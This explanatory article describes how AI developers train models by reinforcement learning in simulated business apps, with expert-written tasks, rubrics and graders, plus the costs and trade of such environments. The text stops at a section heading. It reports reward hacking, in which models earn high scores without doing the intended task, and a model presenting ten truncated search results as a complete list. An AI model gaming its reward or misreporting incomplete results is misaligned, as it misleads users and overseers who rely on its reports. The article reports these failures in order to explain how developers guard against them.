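# Training AI models on simulated apps and expert-written tasks, and what happens when experts can no longer stump them

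## How a model learns from tasks it attempts

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these by training, which means repeatedly running the program on data, measuring how far its output falls short of some goal, and adjusting the weights slightly. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) in several stages. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This stage has grown quickly since late 2024 and has created a new line of work, in which start-ups build imitation office software for models to practise in, and linguists, data scientists and young doctors are paid to teach models things they cannot yet do.

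### From text to tasks

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of plain text, and the training program corrects the weights according to the size of the error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six openly released models, the largest of which trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pre-training took most of the computing and gave the model most of its knowledge.

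A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it is given. When asked a question, it may reply with four more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the problem as a mismatch between the training objective, predicting the next word of a web page, and the goal of doing what a user asks. Their first step at OpenAI was to have contractors write good responses to requests and to train the model, on about 13,000 prompts, to reproduce responses of that kind. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict text, but the text is now chosen as an example of good behaviour.

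*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that people's written-out reasoning is slow to collect and that a model trained to imitate it cannot get past the level of the people who wrote it. The second claim is perhaps too strong, since a model can draw on the best work of many people at once. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to imitate. The developer supplies a task and a way of scoring the result, the model attempts the task, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more likely.

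The stages do not always come in this order. The *K2-Horizon* team included recordings of agents at work in the later part of text training. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system. The team then ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, including search, tool use and office-style knowledge work, and merged the five resulting models into one. Finally, it trained the merged model on a round of worked examples to repair gaps that testing had exposed. DeepSeek left out the worked examples entirely for its experimental model R1-Zero.

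### One task on a copy of a rental site

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for an article in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They give the example of a copy of Airbnb and an instruction to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on given dates. A few invented details help explain the terms.

The *environment* is the simulated setting in which the model acts. It consists of the listings and calendars in the database, the clicks and keystrokes the model can make, and the rules for how each action changes what comes next. For example, ticking "two bedrooms" shortens the list, and booking a flat takes it off the calendar.

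A *task* consists of an instruction and a *grader*, which is whatever scores the model's attempt. Suppose the instruction asks for the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for the four nights from 3 May. The task's author works out the answer beforehand, say a flat in Alfama at €61 a night, and saves it as the *answer key*. In this case, the grader is a few lines of code that compare the model's answer with the key. The model gets a *reward* of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.

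A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. In one rollout, the model types in the city and the dates and reports the flat at the top of the page. The site lists promoted flats first, so the reward is 0. In another, the model filters for two bedrooms, sorts by price and opens the top result to make sure the dates are free, and the reward is 1. Training compares such attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make filtering, sorting and checking more likely, without anyone demonstrating these steps. The developer hopes that, over thousands of tasks, this becomes a habit that also holds on sites the model has never practised on.

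*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formalises the same distinction by defining an environment as a triple ⟨S, A, P⟩. S is the set of possible states (which page is open, which filters are on, which flats are free), A is the set of actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A task adds ⟨R, ρ₀, γ, H⟩: a reward function R, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and a horizon H that determines when the attempt ends. With a different R, the same rental site can be used for a different task, such as cancelling a booking or finding a flat that takes dogs.

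Practitioners use these words more loosely. Barber and Denain found that one copy of an application might support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often holds just one, because a snapshot of a code project is easy to set up. Most mathematics problems hardly need an environment.

Laboratories use an environment and its tasks to train models by reinforcement learning, to test models by recording their scores without changing the weights, and to collect successful rollouts for a model to imitate. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for tests by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Imitation makes sense when it is easy to get a good rollout but hard to get a trustworthy grader, since a model can learn from a single good recording. One founder added that laboratories behind the leaders lean towards imitation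 because reinforcement learning is hard to run on a large scale.

### From preference ratings to results that a program can check

Reinforcement learning of language models began with people's opinions. After training a model on worked examples, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer, and used its prediction as the reward. Contractors preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The method works for tone, helpfulness and following instructions, where no answer key exists, and developers still use it.

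Its weakness is that the reward is a guess about what people would like. A model pushed hard enough towards a high score finds responses that the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the DeepSeek team kept learned reward models out of its training on reasoning for this reason. In the finished model's last reinforcement learning stage, which ran for 1,700 steps, the team used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because it had found that more steps with them risked reward hacking.

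When a program can check the result of a task, training doesn't have to rely on a reward model's guess. The program compares the final number in a math answer with the answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and described it as the older method with a verification function in place of the reward model.

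Laboratories acted on evidence that models keep improving with more of this training. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing for reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek published its own four months later. DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero only for a correct final answer and for setting out its response in the required format. During training, the model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other routes when one failed, although nobody had shown it how to do either.

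These two results largely explain the method's appeal. Such a check is easy to run a million times and harder for a model to exploit than a learned guess, so a developer can keep training past the point where DeepSeek, using preference rewards, had to stop. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed that nearly every major laboratory had models that reason in this way by the end of 2025, and Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, judged that the method had dominated the year's development. The research firm SemiAnalysis goes further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reporting that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, so that 18 months of improvement came from the later stages of training alone.

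Developers still use the older methods, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models go through a great deal of preference training. Much valuable work, such as writing a legal memo, can't be marked right or wrong like a sum, but its quality isn't just a matter of taste either. For such work developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that a model judge (a language model acting as grader) uses to score a response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a drawback of this method is its heavy dependence on how good the judge is.

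The change also appears to have reached the companies that sell training data. A product head at Scale AI, one of the largest, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure covers only one vendor's work and does not show how laboratories divide their computing. For *K2-Horizon*, at least, most of the computing still went into pre-training.

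### Copied apps and hired experts

Once more computing reliably improves a model, the developer needs tasks to use it on. Barber and Denain argue that extra computing for reinforcement learning is largely wasted without varied, well-made tasks. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. Office work has no comparable stock of ready-made problems, so someone has to build a simulated office and write the problems.

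In September 2025 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed more heavily to training models on fake copies of apps, which the industry also calls gyms, and to paying experts in many fields to teach the models new things. A companion article in The Information named some of the apps, including Salesforce (customer relations), Zendesk (customer support) and Cerner (health records). The trade journalist Thomas Morgan wrote in *Will OpenAI Be a Threat to Salesforce’s Agentforce?* that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending about $1 billion on such environments over the following year, and that OpenAI expected its costs for environments and experts together to reach $8 billion by 2030. The experts ranged from data scientists at NASA to medical residents.

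The demand has lasted. Palazzolo's later article, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reported a $750 million valuation for Fleet, a two-year-old company that builds and sells these copies.

Training on simulated apps and training on expert-written tasks overlap more than the reporting suggests. A model learns nothing from a copy of a spreadsheet program until someone who knows accounting writes a task for it and decides what counts as a correct result. Experts can also write hard questions, with answers, that don't require a simulated app.

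### What it takes to stump a model

Palazzolo's article in The Information also reported that experts were having much more trouble stumping the models. Stumping a model means setting a sound task, with a correct answer key, that the model fails. The definition is strict because a low score can have causes unrelated to the model.

In the Lisbon example, the flat in Alfama costs €61 a night plus a €50 cleaning fee, or €294 for four nights. Another flat costs €64 a night plus a €10 fee, or €266 in total. The answer key lists the Alfama flat, so when the model picks the other one, the grader returns 0. The model gets no reward, but it has not been stumped. The instruction didn't specify whether "cheapest" meant the nightly rate or the total, and most travellers would agree with the model's choice. A broken filter, or a grader that rejects "61 euros" because the key has "€61", produces the same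 zero.

This is why a task that the model never passes is suspect as well as promising. One founder told Barber and Denain that such a task may be impossible, unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. A model that misses a question once may also get it on the next try, so anyone who claims to have stumped it should report how many attempts it made.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

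People who say that models are outgrowing their teachers often conflate three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that experts find it hard to write tasks the model fails, the second is that experts find it hard to judge the model's work, and the third is that the model does the expert's job better than the expert does.

A mathematics teacher may search for weeks without finding an exam problem that the model gets wrong, yet still be able to mark its answers in seconds with an answer key. Even a mediocre model's work can be hard to judge. A specialist may need days to check a forty-page market analysis with one bad assumption, even if they could easily name a dozen other things the model gets wrong.

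A model can beat experts on test questions without being better at their job. When o1 came out, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and o1 beat them. OpenAI said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve. A chemist also has to choose which question to work on and notice when a sample has gone bad, and exam questions test neither. Conversely, an expert trying to stump a model can pick the strangest case in the field. A model could fail that case every time and still do the ordinary week's work better than most people in the profession.

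So the claims need different kinds of evidence. A count of how many stumping questions an expert can write in a week, like the one a linguist gave The Information, indicates how hard they are to write and little else. To learn whether experts can still judge the work, one would give them work with known faults and see how many they catch. To compare a model with a professional, one would give both the same ordinary jobs and have the results graded by someone who doesn't know which is which.

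## Building a simulated application or workplace

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel explains why a laboratory can't have its model practise on the real Airbnb or Amazon. To train a model to write software, a developer can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of a project and have them all try to add the same missing feature. But if a thousand agents tried to go through the same checkout on Amazon, the company would detect the bots and block them. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has already blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over an agent that shops for its users.

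Patel concludes that a domain must be "grindable" as well as checkable. Developers must be able to run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that starts and responds the same way every time. Models need an enormous number of attempts because they learn very little from each one. Patel estimates that their efficiency in training is about a millionth of a person's. He uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at computer use (operating software through its screen) than at coding, even though it's easy to check whether an order went through. Copies of Slack and Gmail would help, but they take a lot of labour to build. Nobody can build a simulator for starting a business or winning an election. The result takes months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it.

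Patel presents this as one underrated cause among several. He also mentions that pre-training includes less visual material and that video quickly fills the space models have for input. His examples don't separate these causes. A test could have a model use the same copied application through its screen and through typed commands. If the model still did much worse with the screen, a shortage of copies could not be the whole explanation.

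### The setting and its records

CoreCraft is a simulated company built by Surge AI, a firm that sells training data. Surge divides an environment into a "world model" (the overall setting), the entities in it, and the tools for acting on them. CoreCraft's setting is an online shop for computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. Surge chose support because it expects much of AI's economic value to come from day-to-day work, and because the job includes both easy and hard requests. An easy request is to count the refunds from July 2025. In a harder one, the system has flagged a customer's processor and motherboard as incompatible, and the agent has to find the cheapest fix.

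The shop in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties, promotions and compatibility rules. Much of the difficulty comes from how these records relate to each other. In one task, a customer asks whether either of two graphics cards would work with the parts in her last order, and what each would cost her. The agent needs her customer record, because her loyalty tier sets her price. It also needs her order history, the product catalogue and a compatibility check. If two of these records accidentally contradict each other, the task may have no correct answer.

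At Surge, people experienced in such work gradually add the records and tasks within a framework that keeps the relations consistent. Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge, say they add records only to support varied and difficult tasks, since a larger database doesn't by itself provide better practice. They also deliberately include flaws found in real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records.

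A simpler copy would leave most of this out and would still be enough for many tasks. An agent looking up a price, for example, doesn't need a working returns department. But a simplified copy can hide the mistakes a developer most wants to correct. CoreCraft's search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning that there may be more. When Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for every November order of a certain product, it received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. In a copy that returned every match, the model would have got full marks and continued to assume that search results were complete.

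It is still unclear how much this realism helps in training. Mehta and colleagues list a comparison with deliberately simplified versions of CoreCraft as future work. Their employer has a commercial interest in the result.

### Commands or a screen

The agent in CoreCraft works through 23 tools instead of web pages. The tools are commands such as "search orders", "process return" and "validate build compatibility", and the agent calls them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. Each command returns text. This setup is fast and cheap to run, and a failed attempt is easy to diagnose because the log shows the exact commands the agent sent.

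The other option is to give the agent screenshots and have it move a mouse and type. Some business software can only be operated this way, as one founder told Barber and Denain. A model that practises only with commands also gets no practice at finding the right button. A compromise is to have the agent read a structured text description of the page and send clicks to a browser.

Environments with a screen also take more computing resources to run than command-based ones. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek runs its environments. Command-based work mostly fits in containers, which are isolated packages of programs and files that share the host machine's operating system. Computer use generally needs a virtual machine, which runs its own operating system. One of DeepSeek's servers can hold up to 3,200 containers but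 only 800 lightweight virtual machines, and a full Android phone or a graphical desktop takes still more resources.

Whichever interface the developer picks, it should stay the same from training through testing. For a finance environment described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used one set of tools for searching company filings, reading documents and submitting answers. It kept that set for producing worked examples, for reinforcement learning and for testing. Otherwise a model can lose points because the command format is unfamiliar, even when it can do the financial analysis.

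### The customer on the other end

Each CoreCraft request that Surge has published is a single message, and the agent makes as many tool calls as it needs before answering. Real customers leave out details and change their minds, and Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments that include a conversation.

A developer can script the customer's side of the conversation. A script costs almost nothing to run and gives every rollout the same customer, but it fails when the agent asks something the developer didn't foresee, such as which case Penny has. A language model playing the customer can answer such questions. *AutoForge* (2025) reports using GPT-4.1 for this during reinforcement learning, because the training needed many simulated users at once.

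Using a model to play the customer sacrifices some of the repeatability that Patel's argument calls for. Suppose the simulated customer volunteers her order number in one rollout but not in another. The first agent scores higher through luck, and training reinforces whatever it did. A simulated customer may also invent a purchase that isn't in the database. Giving the model that plays the customer a fixed list of facts and a goal reduces both problems, and running several rollouts per task averages out part of the luck.

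### The starting state and the reset

Every rollout of a task has to begin from the same state, including the date, which determines whether a customer can still return a graphics card. Surge packages CoreCraft's records, tools and tasks as a Docker image, a fixed bundle from which a computer can start any number of identical containers. Mehta and colleagues ran 16 rollouts of each training task, each in its own container. When an agent processes a return, the return appears in its own later searches but not in those of the other 15 agents. To reset the shop, the developer discards the container and starts another.

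Running 16 copies is simple, but running as many as DeepSeek does is a serious engineering problem. Huang and colleagues report that one job may request 32,000 copies at once, and that a single cluster of about 160 servers runs over 380,000 copies at its busiest and about 3 million in a day. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training that model demands millions of simultaneous copies. A server can run so many because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model's next action, which leaves the processor free for other copies. Each copy still takes up memory while it waits. When DeepSeek interrupts a training job, the platform pauses that job's copies, reclaims their memory and later resumes each rollout where it stopped.

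The platform can also save the disk of a running copy and start new copies from it, so an agent can install software, arrange files and save the result as a new environment. DeepSeek first removes any files left over from building the environment, since they may contain the answer.

### Environments that models build

Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to build by hand the number of environments that this kind of training needs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how DeepSeek had a model build them:

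1. The model receives a category, such as planning a trip, collects relevant data from the web and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for that database, for example one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves it and another program that checks the solution. The solving program may get its data only through the tools, so an agent with the same tools can do the task too.
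4. It makes the task harder step by step, rewriting both programs and adding tools where necessary.

One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with a limit on meal spending that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

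Others have reduced the human work further. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks that a model generated from about 100 scenario names. For programming, developers can start from real software problems and their fixes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek made this way, with an agent installing whatever each project needed to run. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, reports over 10,000 coding environments built in a similar way.

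These counts are hard to compare. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) mentions just 21 environments, but NVIDIA uses the word for whole areas such as mathematics, code or safety, while a coding environment at Z.ai may be a single project with a single fault. NVIDIA found that training on one environment at a time made the model much worse at other things, whereas training on all 21 together gave steady gains. Surge, however, reports that training in CoreCraft alone raised scores on tasks outside it. The two results may be compatible, since CoreCraft includes many kinds of task and Surge tested on related office work.

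Mehta and colleagues object that generated tasks may have artificial patterns that limit what a model learns from them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* provides some evidence against this. DeepSeek kept its standard training method for that model and credits essentially all of the improvement to generated data and environments that were larger, more varied and easier to check.

But DeepSeek had also switched from inventing each application from web data to imitating software that people use at work. It had employees and outside partners use the model in their daily work and, if they wished, send back records of what happened. It then built tools that reproduce the inputs, outputs and restrictions of the business software in those records. When employees complained about a failure, DeepSeek built environments that recreate it so that the model can practise on it. So although DeepSeek automated the building,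 it moved closer to real workplaces, which is what Surge recommends. As far as these reports show, nobody has yet published a direct comparison of hand-built and generated versions of the same workplace.

Patel expected the slow progress in computer use to speed up once models could build faithful copies of software themselves. DeepSeek's imitation tools are a step in that direction, although they copy the commands behind the software rather than its screens.

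### Telling a broken environment from a hard one

It has become easy to make a bad simulated application. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that there are many useless environments because everyone has an AI write a buggy website. But some defects in a good environment are deliberate, so a developer needs a way to tell them from accidental bugs.

Penny Whitcomb's request shows the difference between a fair obstacle and a defect. She asks for graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the database spells the brand "VortexLabs", so searching for her spelling finds nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Max told her the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches. The spelling is a fair obstacle because an agent can get past it with the tools it has. A compatibility tool that crashed for every graphics card would be a defect, like the broken filter on the rental site.

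A developer can therefore begin by solving the task inside the environment, using only what the agent will have. For coding tasks, a program can do much of this. DeepSeek's program applies the fix that human programmers originally made and accepts the environment only if at least one failing test now passes and no passing test starts to fail. This check catches missing software and tests unrelated to the fault.

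For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek added a review of attempts at each task. Several agents try the task, and another agent reads their rollouts and looks for faults in the environment, factual errors and instructions that don't match the tests. A repair agent fixes the problems, and the task goes through the checks again. The method takes few enough resources to apply to every task, though the reviewing model may miss an error for the same reason the building model made it.

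Some faults are intermittent, such as a container crashing halfway through a rollout. Z.ai records why each attempt failed and discards those in which the environment collapsed, so that the model isn't penalized for faults it didn't cause. DeepSeek counts an attempt as a failure if the agent brought down its own environment, for example by deleting system files. If a developer discarded every crashed attempt without checking the cause, the model wouldn't learn to avoid such damage.

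### What environments cost and who builds them

Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a simple website copy, and one of their interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. The tasks can cost more than the software. Several interviewees gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, the 1,150 tasks that Mehta and colleagues used for training and testing in CoreCraft would cost between $230,000 and $2.3 million.

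Specialised start-ups build many of these environments. Older data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing now build them too, and their main advantage is that they can quickly assign many people to a project. Exclusive use of a supplier's environment costs a laboratory four to five times the usual price. Laboratories also increasingly build their own environments, which saves the supplier's margin and keeps their training plans private. Software companies know their own products best, and Barber and Denain think some of them probably help build environments through partnerships with laboratories.

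There is no reliable total for spending. The $1 billion that Anthropic's leaders discussed was a plan for one company. It's a large sum for imitation software but small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion.

### Sales to Chinese laboratories

In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies. The figure is uncertain because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it came from two data entrepreneurs who relied on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers training data in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that neither Forbes nor later reporting gives a separate figure for environments.

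There is better evidence for some sales of environments. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported in November that it had seen data showing Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. It also cited reports that Surge had sold environments to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot. China accounted for about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but about half of the $100 million a year that AfterQuery, a smaller company, takes in. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese clients, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

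ChinaTalk argues that buyers also benefit from the problems earlier customers uncovered. The first version of an environment usually has bugs or a grader that rewards the wrong thing, and a laboratory discovers this by spending computing power on it. Chinese laboratories reportedly ask for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought because those problems have already been found. Even when an exclusive contract forbids resale, the supplier can use what it learned to build a similar environment properly the first time. Suppliers have good reason to sell widely and soon, since another copy costs them almost nothing and an environment loses its value as models improve.

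Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has no comparable barrier to this trade. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, has called for targeted limits on the sales, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Such limits would raise costs for Chinese laboratories, but probably by less each year, because DeepSeek already generates environments on a large scale and China's own supply industry is growing. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes Chinese data companies that have moved from labelling pictures and text to building tasks, environments and the programs that check them. One of them, UniPat, is less than a year old and was reportedly in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Chinese laboratories now measure how much a purchase improves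 a model's performance, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

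## Writing the tasks and the scoring rules

American and Chinese data companies need people who know a profession well enough to write tasks in it. Mercor has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the laboratories' demand is three to four times what the company can supply, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

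### Hiring and pay

Mercor advertises one of the less specialised roles, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, at $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week of writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants must be taking a master's course, have recently finished one, or have a few years' experience. They send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes and take a short paid test.

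Specialists earn more. Dagens PS gives Mercor's average as $111 an hour, with advertised rates of $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average for AI trainers across the industry is $31. Rates for similar work also differ widely between companies. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, both for work in law, medicine or finance. Some people get much less than the advertised rate. One company promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

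Laboratories usually pay by the task, typically $200 to $2,000. At Mercor's average rate, that would buy 2 to 18 hours of an expert's time, before the supplier takes its margin and pays the reviewers. One founder told Barber and Denain that $20,000 is possible but rare, and that figure comes up for especially complex software engineering. They also cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. A laboratory that buys a cheap task with a bad grader can therefore waste more on computing than it saved on the price of the task.

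### From draft to delivery

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge produced 1,075 tasks that each pack many requirements into one request. An expert drafts the prompt and a reference answer. The rubric is written next, with the reference answer at hand. A second expert then reviews everything independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreements between the two.

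Here is an invented example of why the review matters. Marta, an accountant, writes a task about a baker who plans to close her shop in four years and needs an oven until then. The baker can buy one for €18,000, spend €600 a year on maintenance and then sell it for €4,000, or she can lease one for €380 a month, maintenance included. The model has to write the baker a one-page memo recommending one option. Marta's reference answer is to buy, because buying costs €16,400 over the four years and leasing costs €18,240.

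The second expert works through the prompt without looking at Marta's answer and recommends the lease. He assumes that the baker's money could otherwise earn 5% a year. Buying takes most of the money on the first day, so leasing then comes out about €300 cheaper in today's money. Neither accountant has made a mistake, so the senior reviewer has Marta add a sentence saying that the baker will pay from savings that earn no interest, and the answer key stays the same. Without the second expert, the laboratory would have penalised its model for considering what the money could otherwise earn, as accountants are supposed to do.

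This kind of checking is expensive. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three legal experts work in turn on each Chinese legal task, and paid each expert $44 to $74 per task. The total for 872 tasks was about $154,000, or $177 a task. They later dropped tasks whose rubrics didn't separate good answers from weak ones. Spread over the 649 tasks in the final set, the cost was about $240 each.

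As a shortcut, OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real assignments from current or past jobs, according to *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026). Each submission consists of the request, such as a manager's instructions, and the file the contractor produced in response. OpenAI wanted a human baseline to compare its models against. The request is realistic because somebody really made it, and the reference answer already exists. But the slides or spreadsheets may belong to a former employer. OpenAI tells contractors to remove confidential material but relies on them to recognise it, and even a contractor who cleans a file carefully may breach a non-disclosure agreement.

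Suppliers also have to make sure a person did the work. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone could be certain contractors weren't just using language models. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly for this reason, and has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. If a model wrote Marta's answer key, the key would contain that model's mistakes, and training would reward another model for repeating them. The laboratory would also have paid an accountant's rate for text it could have generated for a few cents.

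### What each kind of grader can check

Marta's task also needs a grader, and there are four main kinds.

| Grader | What it can check | How it fails | Cost of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A number, a name or a choice | It rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form and accepts a lucky guess | Almost nothing |
| Program test | Anything with an effect a program can detect, such as code that runs or a changed record | It accepts poor work that happens to pass the tests | The computing time to run it |
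| Rubric with a model judge | Content, reasoning, tone, fitness for a particular reader | The rubric leaves something out, or the judge misapplies it | Often a fraction of a cent per criterion |
| Human comparison | Overall quality, including things nobody has put into words | It is slow, experts disagree, and a preference doesn't show what was wrong | Minutes of an expert's time |

If the grader only looked for the word "buy", a model that tossed a coin would pass half the time. A program could check that the memo fits on one page but not whether a baker could follow it. Mehta and colleagues make the same complaint about IFEval, a popular test of how well models follow instructions, which uses 25 kinds of requirement that a program can verify. A model can pass by writing nonsense that meets requirements such as avoiding commas and the letter "c".

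Developers can combine graders, using each for what it is good at. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications. An application with an invalid format or broken source code gets a reward of 0, and one that would fail when it runs gets 0.1. Only the rest are scored with a rubric, from 0.2 to 1, so a broken application, however attractive, can't outscore one that works.

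### The size and meaning of a criterion

Mehta and colleagues warn that the usual advice, that each criterion should test one thing, makes the reward worse when taken literally. Suppose Marta splits her rubric into ten criteria. Nine check whether the memo mentions details such as the lease, €380 and 48 months, and the tenth checks the recommendation. A memo that mentions all nine details but gives the baker the wrong advice would score 90%, and training would push the model towards confident, detailed wrong answers. Surge instead aims for criteria that test the smallest unit that is still meaningful. For the oven, that might be the correct total cost of the lease.

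A criterion can also be too broad. "The memo is financially sound" leaves the judge to work out what "sound" means. Chen and colleagues keep their legal criteria very small, with separate ones for citing a provision, identifying when it applies and applying it to the facts, because an inexpensive judge handles these more reliably. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which a model merges the 20 to 30 small items in a rubric into two to five broad ones. Broad criteria are harder to judge, but they are also harder to satisfy without getting the whole thing right.

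Rubric writers also have to work out what the user meant. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. So Surge's rubric writers read several model responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before they write the criteria.

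*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead required experts to write rubrics from the instruction alone, so that no criterion would favour an answer they had already seen. That precaution is reasonable in a dataset for testing judges, but for training it seems more useful to know which mistakes models make.

### Testing a criterion on the judge

During training, a model judge applies the rubric thousands of times with no expert watching. Surge's authors therefore test each criterion on a judge beforehand:

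1. The author drafts the criterion and grades a reference response by hand.
2. The judge grades the same response. If it disagrees, the author looks for an ambiguity in the wording and revises it.
3. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

In the oven task, Marta could change the memo's cost of buying from €16,400 to €20,400, the figure someone would get by forgetting the resale. If the judge still passes the memo, the criterion probably said "states the correct cost" without giving the number. Surge learned to put the correct answer in the criterion, so the judge only has to compare. It also found problems that a style guide wouldn't have predicted. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart". The criterion's author fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial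 stressed consonant sounds.

The third step matters most, because a judge that approves everything would pass the first two whenever the reference response is good. But this step tests the criterion only on errors the author thought of, and a model in training will produce others.

A whole rubric can go through a similar test. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes. For each case, a clinician compared three to five versions of the notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A model then scored both versions three times. The rubric passed only if the best version's lowest score was above the worst version's highest. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, so it seems hard to write criteria that reproduce one's own judgement.

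Chen and colleagues used a check that took less work. They scored answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family and flagged any task on which a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one. This catches many bad rubrics, but it assumes the larger model's answer is better, so it may also flag a good rubric that exposes a real weakness in the larger model. Legal experts reviewed every repair, which reduces that risk.

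### From verdicts to a reward

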